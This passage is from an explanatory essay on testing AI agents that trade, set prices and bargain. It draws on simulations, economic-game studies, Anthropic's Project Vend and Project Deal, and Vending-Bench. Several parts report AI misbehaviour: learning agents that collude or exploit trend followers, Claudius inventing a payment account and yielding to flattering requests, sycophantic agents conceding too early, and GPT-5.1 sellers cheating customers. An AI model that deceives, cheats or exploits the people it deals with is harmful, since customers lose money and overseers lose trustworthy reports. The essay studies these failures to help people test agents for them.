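The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. β is positive if most traders follow the herd and negative if most trade against the last move. When the magnitude of β equals the typical effect of news, a fall follows a fall 84 per cent of the time in the herding market and 16 per cent of the time in the contrarian market. Runs of falling prices last an average of 6.3 periods in the herding market and 1.2 in the contrarian one. Both markets have the same volatility, trading volume and share of falling periods, so an owner or regulator who monitors only those figures can't tell them apart.

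A simple count can show whether herding dominates, which it does if more than half of returns have the same direction as the one before. When β is a tenth of the typical effect of news, Aldridge's formula implies that about 2,700 observations, or less than four months of hourly prices, are enough to be right 95 per cent of the time. Aldridge used a related statistic on the real cryptocurrency data and found no significant herding from hour to hour.

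The herd-followers' bad runs were so short because, in the model, they sell half their full position after each fall. Within two hours they hold nothing and can't lose more. Their selling would still prolong the fall for everyone else.

Aldridge then let profit-seeking agents choose whether to join a herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against it always lost money. In one simulation, when 15 per cent of the agents joined at the start, nearly all ended up staying out. When 40 per cent joined at the start, 98 per cent ended up in the herd, and the average run of falls lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6. An agent that appears to stabilise a market when tested alone can therefore make it less stable when other agents are trading too.

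Market makers can shorten these runs. But in the model they all leave at once if too much capital is following the trend, and they return only after that capital has fallen well below the level at which they left. In one example, they left when it reached 0.51 units and returned only when it fell below 0.21. Real markets may be steadier, because the model omits arbitrage with an outside market, which would give some traders a reason to trade against the trend.

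### When people choose the robots

Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, gave the programs to people. They recruited 137 participants at Monash University and the University of Melbourne for 17 trading sessions, usually with eight people in each. Participants traded a stock that paid an average dividend of 50 cents in each of 15 periods and was then worthless. They knew that its value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. People in such experiments still regularly push the price far above the stock's value.

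In 13 sessions, participants could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices the participants chose. The robots didn't learn. Some posted offers, while others accepted attractive offers when they appeared. The researchers expected robots to reduce bubbles, because choosing a rule in advance would make people think about what the stock is worth.

Bubbles were about as large with robots as without them. Prices differed from the stock's value by an average of $1.79 in the manual sessions and $1.61 to $2.09 in the three kinds of robot session, and the differences were not statistically significant. The gap between bids and offers was wider with robots, especially in the first ten periods. Robot sessions also had more sudden price jumps and crashes early on, but the increase was clearly significant only where participants had to use a robot or pay a penalty.

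The likely reason is that participants misjudged one another. In one session they launched 35 robots in the first period, but only about five were running at any moment because participants kept replacing those that didn't suit the market. People who combined robots with manual trading earned more than the others, and trades that included a manual order were less likely to be part of a crash. Each session had only a few students, and the robots followed fixed rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning agents. It does suggest that the first hours after many people deploy new programs are risky, and that owners should keep trading staff at work during them.

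### What simulation can show

A simulation can show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions produce it. Researchers can rerun a market thousands of times, change one thing at a time and see why each trader acted. Goldstein adds that learning algorithms, unlike human volunteers, don't know whether they are in a laboratory, so their behaviour there should carry over to real markets. That is a good argument about the algorithms, but the market is still invented. In their 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept.

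A simulation's result can depend on a single assumption. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulates a single learning institution among 20,000 retail traders who follow the herd. The institution discovered a repeating strategy for exploiting them, but only when an order's effect on the price grew with the square root of its size, so that an order four times as large moved the price only twice as far.

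Using recorded data avoids the need to invent traders, but recorded traders cannot react to the agents. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) lists this among its limitations, since the traders in its historical records never change their prices or withdraw in response. An agent trained on such data learns that its own trades hardly affect the market, which is what portfolio insurers assumed about their trades in 1987.

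Simulations also cannot show how often any of this happens in practice. None of these studies traces a real crash or bubble to learning agents or language models. The closest thing to an official finding in them is a general remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that high-frequency trading machines had shown signs of cooperating by themselves. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Records like those from the 2010 crash show which accounts traded but not whether a program had learned its strategy, so an investigator would also need the program and its training history.

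### Testing the agent in company

The simulated test for pricing programs also suits trading agents, with some additions. The market should include trend followers and market makers who can leave, and the owner should try several levels of noise and several rules for how orders affect prices. The owner should also compare each run with an otherwise identical one without the agent, to see what the agent changed.

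Because the simulation's designer knows each asset's true value, the owner can score the agent's profit on a scale from 0 (the competitive profit) to 1 (the highest joint profit). In the two-speculator example these profits are $160 and $180, so an agent earning $175 scores 0.75. To tell whether a high score comes from punishment or a shared learning error, the owner can force one agent to place larger orders and watch whether the others retaliate, much as in the pricing test. Having the agents experiment more during training may correct a learning error.

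To detect whether an agent exploits trend followers, its owner should compare their profits and losses with and without the agent. The owner should also look for cases where the agent buys an asset above its own estimate of the asset's value, then sells to people who bought because the price was rising. An agent that isn't exploiting trend followers has few reasons to pay more than its own estimate. If this pattern appears, the owner should change the agent's goal, for example by forbidding such purchases, and retrain it. Giving the agent better data about investors would only help it time these trades.

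## Testing how well a language model predicts people's choices

A language-model agent's training text already contains a great deal about how people behave, so the agent doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. Before relying on that knowledge, an owner should ask how the model itself plays a game, how it predicts people will play, and how people play against it. People often treat a study of one of these questions as evidence about another. A simple guessing game shows how the questions differ.

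### The guessing game

Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone worked that out and guessed 33, the best guess would be about 22. Another step of the same reasoning gives about 15, and so on. Perfect reasoners who expect each other to reason perfectly all guess 0.

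Real people stop after a step or two of reasoning. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments guessed 36.73 on average. None chose 0, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

The winning guess can be calculated from the other players' average. If there are n players, the others average m, and the target is a fraction p of the overall average, the best guess is

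x = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

For 18 players, an average of 36.73 and a target of two thirds, the best guess, x, is about 24. An agent that expects perfect reasoners guesses 0 and loses to anyone who guesses between 1 and 46. But 24 is right only for the first round, because players' guesses fall towards 0 as they see the results of earlier rounds. The agent therefore also has to predict how quickly people learn.

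### How models play

Alekseenko and colleagues asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to play against groups described in the same way as the people in earlier experiments. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 set-ups. The table shows their average guesses against Nagel's students, with the winning guesses worked out from the formula:

| | Target is two thirds of the average | Target is half the average |
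|---|---|---|
| Students' average | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| Winning guess | 24.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The researchers conclude that the models play in a more sophisticated way than people, because their guesses are closer to 0. But to win, a player should guess well below the human average. By that standard GPT-4o did well in the two-thirds game, though perhaps by luck, since it guessed almost the same number when the target changed. Llama seems to have guessed as if its opponents would reason almost perfectly, and it would have lost badly in both games.

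The instructions also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so its answer may be an attempt to win, an imitation of a student, or both.

Some models adjusted sensibly to their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its guess from 20.6 against first-year economics students to 15.3 against people at game theory conferences, and each guess was within three points of the winning number. Gemini guessed 23.3 against the students, which was too high, and 7.4 against the experts, which was too low.

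With only two players, the lower number always wins, so the textbook answer of 0 is the right choice whatever the opponent does. All five models missed it, averaging between 19 and 26 against students. Most people also missed it in the original experiment, where only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of conference-goers chose 0. An agent can therefore overestimate how much other people reason while reasoning too little itself.

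*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the main test of newer models, compared 20 models, some released as recently as July 2026, with records from MobLab, a platform where people play economic games. In one task, each model played 1,000 guessing-game sessions against recorded human guesses and saw the averages of any earlier rounds. The best models won 17 per cent of their sessions. That may not be a poor result, because in a group of ten the average player wins only 10 per cent of the time.

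GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, won 17 per cent of its sessions, while the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 8 and 10 per cent. Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent, so newer models don't always do worse. In a separate test of first-round guesses, GPT-5.4's answers were 35.5 points away from people's on average. Always guessing 0, the textbook answer, would produce that gap if people's guesses averaged 35.5, so GPT-5.4 was probably doing that.

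### How models predict people will choose

A language model can play a game the way game theory prescribes and still correctly predict that most people won't. To test this, researchers have to ask it to predict what people will do.

Liu and colleagues tested leading language models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had faced. The researchers measured how closely choices followed expected value, which is each gamble's average payoff, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People's real choices scored 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions scored 0.94, and their correlation with people's real choices was only 0.61.

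Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not reliably more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

Newer models do much better when asked about a whole population. Huang and colleagues had models play a set of economic games many times, and separately asked them what share of people would make each choice. They then measured how far the answers would have to move, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match the recorded choices. Two random samples of the same people would differ by about 2 points on this measure.

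| Model | Distance from people when the model plays | Distance when it describes how people play |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The three general models describe people far better than they imitate them, so watching how such a model plays is a poor way to find out what it predicts others will do. An owner should ask it for a forecast and then check that its actions follow from that forecast. An agent can describe people correctly and still act as if they reasoned perfectly.

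Centaur shows the opposite pattern, imitating people better than it describes them. Its makers trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments. It correctly answered only 38 per cent of questions from an economics contest, compared with about 95 per cent for the three general models. A company might use such a model to forecast customers' choices, but it would need a different one to decide how to respond to those choices.

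Predicting what one particular person will do remains difficult. Even when given a person's earlier moves in a game, the best model, Claude Opus 5, missed the next move by an average of 17.7 points out of 100. A customer's past behaviour is still much more useful for prediction than a description of who they are. In a personality survey with five possible answers to each question, no model guessed more than 32 per cent of answers correctly from a person's age, race and gender, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Claude Opus 5 got 49 per cent right when given the person's other 49 answers.

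### How people play against models

A forecast that is accurate about how people treat each other may be wrong about how they treat a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*) had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed 0 was 4 per cent against people and 15 per cent against the models.

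Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to that answer. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

Both models, early versions from 2023, had guessed 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their result, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A similar mistake could matter more against a bargaining agent. A customer may refuse to negotiate with a machine they expect to be unusually clever, or ask for more from one they expect to cooperate.

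Practice may explain part of the drop from 29 to 23, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several similar games before the game against people used in this comparison, and their average fell by only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance.

In a different game, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Yet* that most people barely changed their plans when some of their opponents were language models. More than 200 volunteers divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sent more trips to a state won it. They could submit separate plans for three tournaments: one against people, one that added a few language models, and one in which half the opponents were models.

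People also took all top ten places in every tournament. The plan that won the first two tournaments sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. It beats an almost even split of about 11 trips to each state by winning five states and giving up the other four. The models tended to use simpler and more predictable plans.

Volunteers playing for signed books had little reason to work out three separate plans, so the tournament may understate how much people adjust when money is at stake. The two studies suggest that any adjustment depends on the game and on what people believe about the model, so an owner can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every forecast.

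### Can models be made to choose like people?

Teo argues in the 2026 survey that better prompts and training will not close the gap between models and people. In Teo's account, people depart from the textbook answer because their time, memory and attention are limited, while a model reproduces textbook solutions from its training data and so lacks those departures. Because the survey relies largely on abstracts, it is more useful for finding studies than for measuring the gap.

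Several of the studies it lists don't fit the theory. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is never to cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, so the model was further from the textbook answer than people were. In auctions for items whose value nobody knew for certain, GPT-4 overpaid as people do, an error known as the winner's curse. The theory also predicts that models will give the textbook answer of 0 in the guessing game, because it is another standard classroom example, but most of the models Alekseenko and colleagues tested gave answers well above 0.

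The survey also lists a study by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4's play in several games was, on average, statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person's. But a model can match people's average choice and still miss how much their choices differ. If half of a shop's customers would pay up to $10 and half would pay up to $30, a model whose simulated customers would all pay up to $20 has the right average. A shop that relied on the model and charged $20 would lose half its customers.

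Current models' answers still vary less than people's. Huang and colleagues found that the leading general models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the variation among people. Centaur reproduced 93 per cent, though its averages were less accurate than those of the best general models.

Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human choices, then tested them on different people. Training reduced the models' errors in predicting the spread of people's choices by 46 to 63 per cent, but reduced their errors about individuals by only 4 to 12 per cent. The training data covered the survey and most of the games used in the tests, so these results don't show how well the models would predict an unfamiliar kind of decision.

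Teo would reply that a model trained this way still copies examples of human behaviour, whereas people choose as they do because their reasoning is limited. That may be how models work, but a company that needs a forecast only has to know whether the forecast is accurate.

Some newer results support the theory better. GPT-5.4 seems to give the textbook answer in the guessing game. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that as models became more advanced, their answers became more human in tasks about preferences, but advanced, large models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. An upgrade could therefore bring an agent's preferences closer to a customer's while moving its beliefs further away.

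Models also have trouble imitating how people's choices change over time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a four-player, ten-round game. Each player gets 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a shared pot, which pays each of the four players 0.4 tokens for every token in it. People start by giving about half and gradually give less as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size. Changing the settings could make their choices more varied but did not make them learn as people do.

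Companies can already get useful forecasts of how a large group will choose in a familiar situation, so the evidence contradicts the claim that nothing can close the gap between a model's predictions and people's choices. Forecasts about individuals, or about how people will behave after months of dealing with a system, are much less reliable.

### Customers played by a language model

Testing an agent on simulated customers can miss its mistakes about how people choose, because the simulation may contain the same mistakes. Simulated customers are still appealing because they are cheap and available at any hour.

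Suppose, for example, that Llama 4 Maverick plays the part of Nagel's students in the guessing game. Its guesses average 2.8, so an agent that guesses 2 does very well in the simulation. Against the real students, the same agent would lose to anyone who guessed between 3 and 44. Running the simulation a thousand more times would not correct the error, but it would make the agent's owner more confident in the wrong answer.

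The artificial customers suggested for the airline check are safer in this respect because the owner has written the rules they follow, and so knows the assumptions and can change them. When a language model simulates the customer, nobody has written the assumptions down.

Using another company's model to simulate the customers may not help much. Liu and colleagues tested five models from three companies, and all five overestimated how rational people are when reasoning step by step. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that leading models have similar designs and largely overlapping training data.

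Human reviewers may miss the error too. Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer what people wanted from what they had chosen, and compared the answers with those of human volunteers. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the volunteers' at 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A manager who reads transcripts of simulated customers may therefore find them convincing even though the simulated customers choose more rationally than real ones do.

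Companies often try to make simulated customers more realistic by giving each one a persona, such as a retired teacher on a tight budget. According to Reusens and colleagues, models follow personas inconsistently, especially when a persona's preferences are unusual, and can turn them into stereotypes. They also cite evidence that models respond more strongly than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A new page layout could therefore do well in simulation but have little effect on real customers.

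Markets of language models also reproduce human trading imperfectly. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, compared models with people in laboratory market experiments. Like people and unlike textbook traders, the models were not perfectly rational, but their behaviour varied less than people's. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), by Maresca, cites another study in which language models trading with each other kept prices close to an asset's true value and produced much smaller bubbles than human traders do.

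Maresca's own study shows how hard such a result is to interpret. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If the event is two years away, traders may prefer to keep their money elsewhere, which makes prices less accurate. In Maresca's simulation with language-model traders, moving the event from four days away to two years away distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points. An analysis of real markets found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points.

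Maresca suggests that earlier research may have overstated the problem, since real markets also have less information about distant events. The simulated traders may instead have been unlike real ones. Excessive rationality can't fully explain the result, because a standard theory of rational traders predicts a distortion of about 6 points. The simulation alone can't show which explanation is right. Its other main result, that paying interest raised the share of wealth traders invested from 17 to 62 per cent, also needs confirming with real traders.

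Simulated customers are still useful for finding software faults, such as an agent that offers the same refund twice. They are also a reasonable stand-in for customers who will send AI agents to shop for them. But to test anything that depends on how people choose, the owner needs records of real customers' decisions.

### A test against recorded choices

The owner should collect several thousand past decisions by the kind of people the agent will deal with. Each record should show the offer, the alternatives, what the person knew and what they did, including refusals. The company's own records from after the model's training ended are better than published experiments, because the training data may contain the published results.

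The agent should then predict the response to each offer without seeing the outcome. As in the pricing test, the owner should use the model and instructions planned for real use, and test again if either changes. The agent should give its predictions as probabilities, for example that 60 per cent of such customers will accept, and should be tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The owner should also ask separately what the agent would choose in the customer's place. If these choices largely match its predictions, that suggests the agent is assuming customers would choose as it does.

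The owner needs to compare the agent's predictions with at least two simpler forecasts. One is the average acceptance rate for similar offers in the past, and the other assumes that everyone takes the option worth most to them. If the agent can't beat the past average, its predictions add nothing. If its errors resemble those of the second forecast, it probably expects people to be more rational than they are.

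The owner should judge the errors by what they would cost. Suppose a company settles complaints by offering a partial refund, and a customer who refuses costs it $100 in total. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Refund offered | Agent's predicted acceptance | Recorded acceptance | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90% | 20% | $19 | $82 |
| $30 | 95% | 60% | $33.50 | $58 |
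| $50 | 98% | 90% | $51 | $55 |

The agent's prediction is nearly right for the $50 offer but badly wrong for the $10 offer, which it would choose. Each complaint would then cost the company $27 more than necessary. The average error across all past offers could still be small if staff had rarely offered as little as $10. The owner should therefore check each offer level separately, using about 400 decisions per level to measure the acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points.

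A company's records of past offers are reliable only if similar people received the different offers. If staff kept the low offers for customers who seemed easy to satisfy, the recorded acceptance rate for those offers will be too high for other customers. Offers that the company varied at random are much better evidence. If the company has never made an offer as low as the one the agent wants to make, it has no record to test the prediction against, and the agent should not make that offer outside a controlled trial.

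The agent's owner should also break down the results by type of customer and by how often each customer has dealt with the company. An agent that predicts first purchases well may be wrong about regular customers who have learned to wait for a discount. To test predictions about repeated dealings, the owner can give the agent the first few rounds of a recorded negotiation and ask it to predict the next round.

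If the agent fails, the owner can give it the recorded acceptance rates or train a separate forecasting model on them. The owner should then test either version on new records, because it already uses the results from the old ones. If the records come from customers who were dealing with human staff, the owner will still need a live trial to find out how customers respond to a machine, even if the score is good.

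## Running trials with language-model agents that buy, sell and bargain

For about a month in early 2025, a language model ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the agent into discounts and gifts. No one could have predicted this from records of past sales, which don't show how people treat an agent once they discover what it will give them.

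### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff nicknamed Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because the model could not process a whole month of messages at once. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler.

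Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for sensitive items, but it was much worse at making money. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also persuaded it to issue many discount codes, to lower prices it had already quoted, and to give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

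Only some of these failures came from misjudging people:

| What Claudius did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online | Poor business sense, since the customer had named the price |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Invented information |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | No research before quoting a price |
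| Charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could have it free | Misjudging customers, even after one of them pointed this out |
| Announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days | Poor memory or weak instructions |

The discounts are the hardest to classify. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, planned to stop, but it later went back to offering discounts. Ignorance of its customers doesn't explain this, because it could follow the argument. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would put the fault in the goal, u(a,r) in the formula for expected payoff, because the agent behaved as if pleasing a customer were worth something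 in itself.

### What changed in the second phase

The shop did better later in 2025, with newer models and better tools. The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a business that had machines in San Francisco, New York and London and now rarely had a losing week. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either, which led to higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes, so a good part of the earlier trouble probably came from a lack of information and firm instructions.

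Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, named Seymour Cash, to make it less generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and gifts by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

Even the fall in discounts is hard to interpret, because employees had begun to tire of asking for them. Suppose they make 100 requests in one month and the agent grants 50, and six months later they make 20 and it grants 10. The number of discounts has fallen by 80 per cent, but the agent is as easy to persuade as before.

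Other employees found new weaknesses. One asked Claudius to fix a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the January price was higher, and the employee would pay it if the price was lower. The shop would owe $60 if the price reached 80 cents, the top of the range Seymour had found. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts for onions. The agents didn't know the law, and they had also accepted a bet without considering that the person proposing it might know more about onion prices than they did.

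The clearest case of misplaced trust came when staff voted on a name for the AI manager. An employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused the name with the job and announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive. Anthropic had to give the post back to Seymour. Only the first mistake was a false assumption about people, since Claudius would have been right to count the votes if the employee's claim had been true.

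Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit the shop. The newsroom's agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reported. Anthropic's staff had grown bored of testing the system, but people with fresh ideas could evidently still defeat it.

### Trusting what people say

The airline's and Uber's programs relied on what people did, so people could mislead them only by acting differently. A language-model agent also takes in what people say, and making a false statement takes almost no effort. The airline's formula went wrong because it was built on the assumption that customers would not react to it, while a helpful model can go wrong by accepting customers' claims as true and their requests as fair.

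Believing people is often the right policy. Suppose an agent refunds R to anyone who says the machine kept their money, a share q of such claims are honest, and checking a claim costs c. Checking pays only if

(1 − q) · R > c

If a refund is $5, a check costs $1 and 95 per cent of claims are honest, checking saves an average of 25 cents a claim, which is less than it costs. But if customers learn that the agent never checks, more of them will make false claims. Once only 60 per cent of claims are honest, checking saves an average of $2 a claim and is worth doing. An agent that still pays without checking is then making the airline's mistake too, because it treats customers' honesty as independent of its own policy.

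Training may make this harder to correct. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, cite research showing that models trained on people's ratings of their answers tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. They suggest this could make an agent concede too early in a negotiation, however well it has reasoned about the deal. This could plausibly explain Claudius's discounts too, but neither study separates the effect of training from that of weak instructions.

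### Buying from someone who knows more

A buyer can be too trusting without believing any particular statement the seller makes. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied markets like car repair, where the seller both diagnoses and fixes the problem.

In their market, half the customers have a small problem and half a big one, and having it solved is worth 10. A small repair costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems. A big repair costs 6 and solves either. Customers don't know which they need, and must pay even if the repair fails. They can also stay away, which is worth 1.6. Suppose that they can at least see which repair they got, so the seller has to charge the right price for it. A selfish seller will then do whichever repair brings more profit, and an indifferent one is assumed to be honest:

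| Price of small repair | Price of big repair | Seller's profit on each | What a selfish seller does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | The repair that is needed | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the small repair | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the big repair | 2 |

A customer who assumes sellers are honest prefers the second row to the first, because the big repair is cheaper. That customer expects to gain 5.5 on average but gets 2, since half the repairs fail. The customer needs to look at the seller's profit on each repair, which shows whether the seller has a reason to cheat.

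Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four customers. In one-round markets, customers mostly stayed away unless sellers were liable for solving the problem or the instructions included a preference for efficient outcomes. Over 16 rounds, most customers took part, but they looked at how low the prices were and ignored the profits sellers made at those prices. Sellers with selfish instructions, or no special ones, kept cheating. Markets where customers could see which repair they got worked no better than markets with no rules. Letting customers recognise sellers who had treated them badly also helped little.

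The model had answered every question about the rules correctly, so it understood the game. In the longer markets, it cheated when it was the seller but failed to allow for cheating when it was the customer. Instructing sellers to dislike unequal outcomes almost ended failed repairs, though it made unnecessary big repairs more common. The agents took part more often than people in an earlier experiment and paid lower prices, but gave most of their business to fewer sellers. The study covers only one model, but it gives owners of purchasing agents a good reason not to use the price paid as the main measure of success.

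People may also trust an agent too little. In an earlier experiment that Erlei and Meub describe, human customers trusted language-model experts less than human ones if they could not see the model's goal. Well-meaning human sellers could win business from selfish competitors by handing their decisions to a model whose goal was public.

### Agents that bargain for their users

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude sell their unwanted belongings to one another. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting their users. Their 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One employee's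 agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, though employees exchanged goods in only one. In two versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee unknowingly had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

The weaker model, Haiku, cost its users money. They completed about two fewer deals than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on average, than a Haiku agent. These are large differences when the average price was $20.05. The estimates may be a little too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better ones.

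A broken folding bicycle shows what was at stake. Opus sold it for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Suppose, with invented limits, that its owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80:

| Seller's agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Haiku | $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |

The total is the same, so the better agent only moves $27 from the buyer to the seller. A marketplace's count of completed sales would not change, and neither user has an obvious reason to complain, because both did better than their limits.

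Users seemed not to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of both, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 ranked the Haiku market higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The survey is too small to rule out that some people could tell, but it is enough to show that an owner should not rely on satisfaction scores to detect a weak agent.

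In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, and buyers who did so did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is hard to reconcile with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's characteristics and their instructions to their agents did affect the results. Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues, which may have limited the effect of hard bargaining.

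Agents may also choose badly before any bargaining starts. In 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with the agents of competing businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality. Customers' agents came close to the best possible result only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew.

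Fixed rules can make negotiations more reliable. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in 30 negotiations per set-up. When the agents could write freely, they reached agreement about 97 per cent of the time with one model and 93 per cent with the other. When they had to take turns making formal offers, they always reached agreement. Results also varied less when software checked each message against the rules. But agreement is a poor measure of success if a person's agent gives in too easily.

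The same study found that rules don't guarantee sensible behaviour. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did this every time, and the other in only 3.3 per cent of trials, although its bids were usually close. Three agents managed to divide goods fairly in only 4.2 per cent of trials.

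### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulated business, where it can compare many models under the same conditions. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

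These are some of the most recent scores, rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The scores for the first and sixth models come from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), and the others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the best score.

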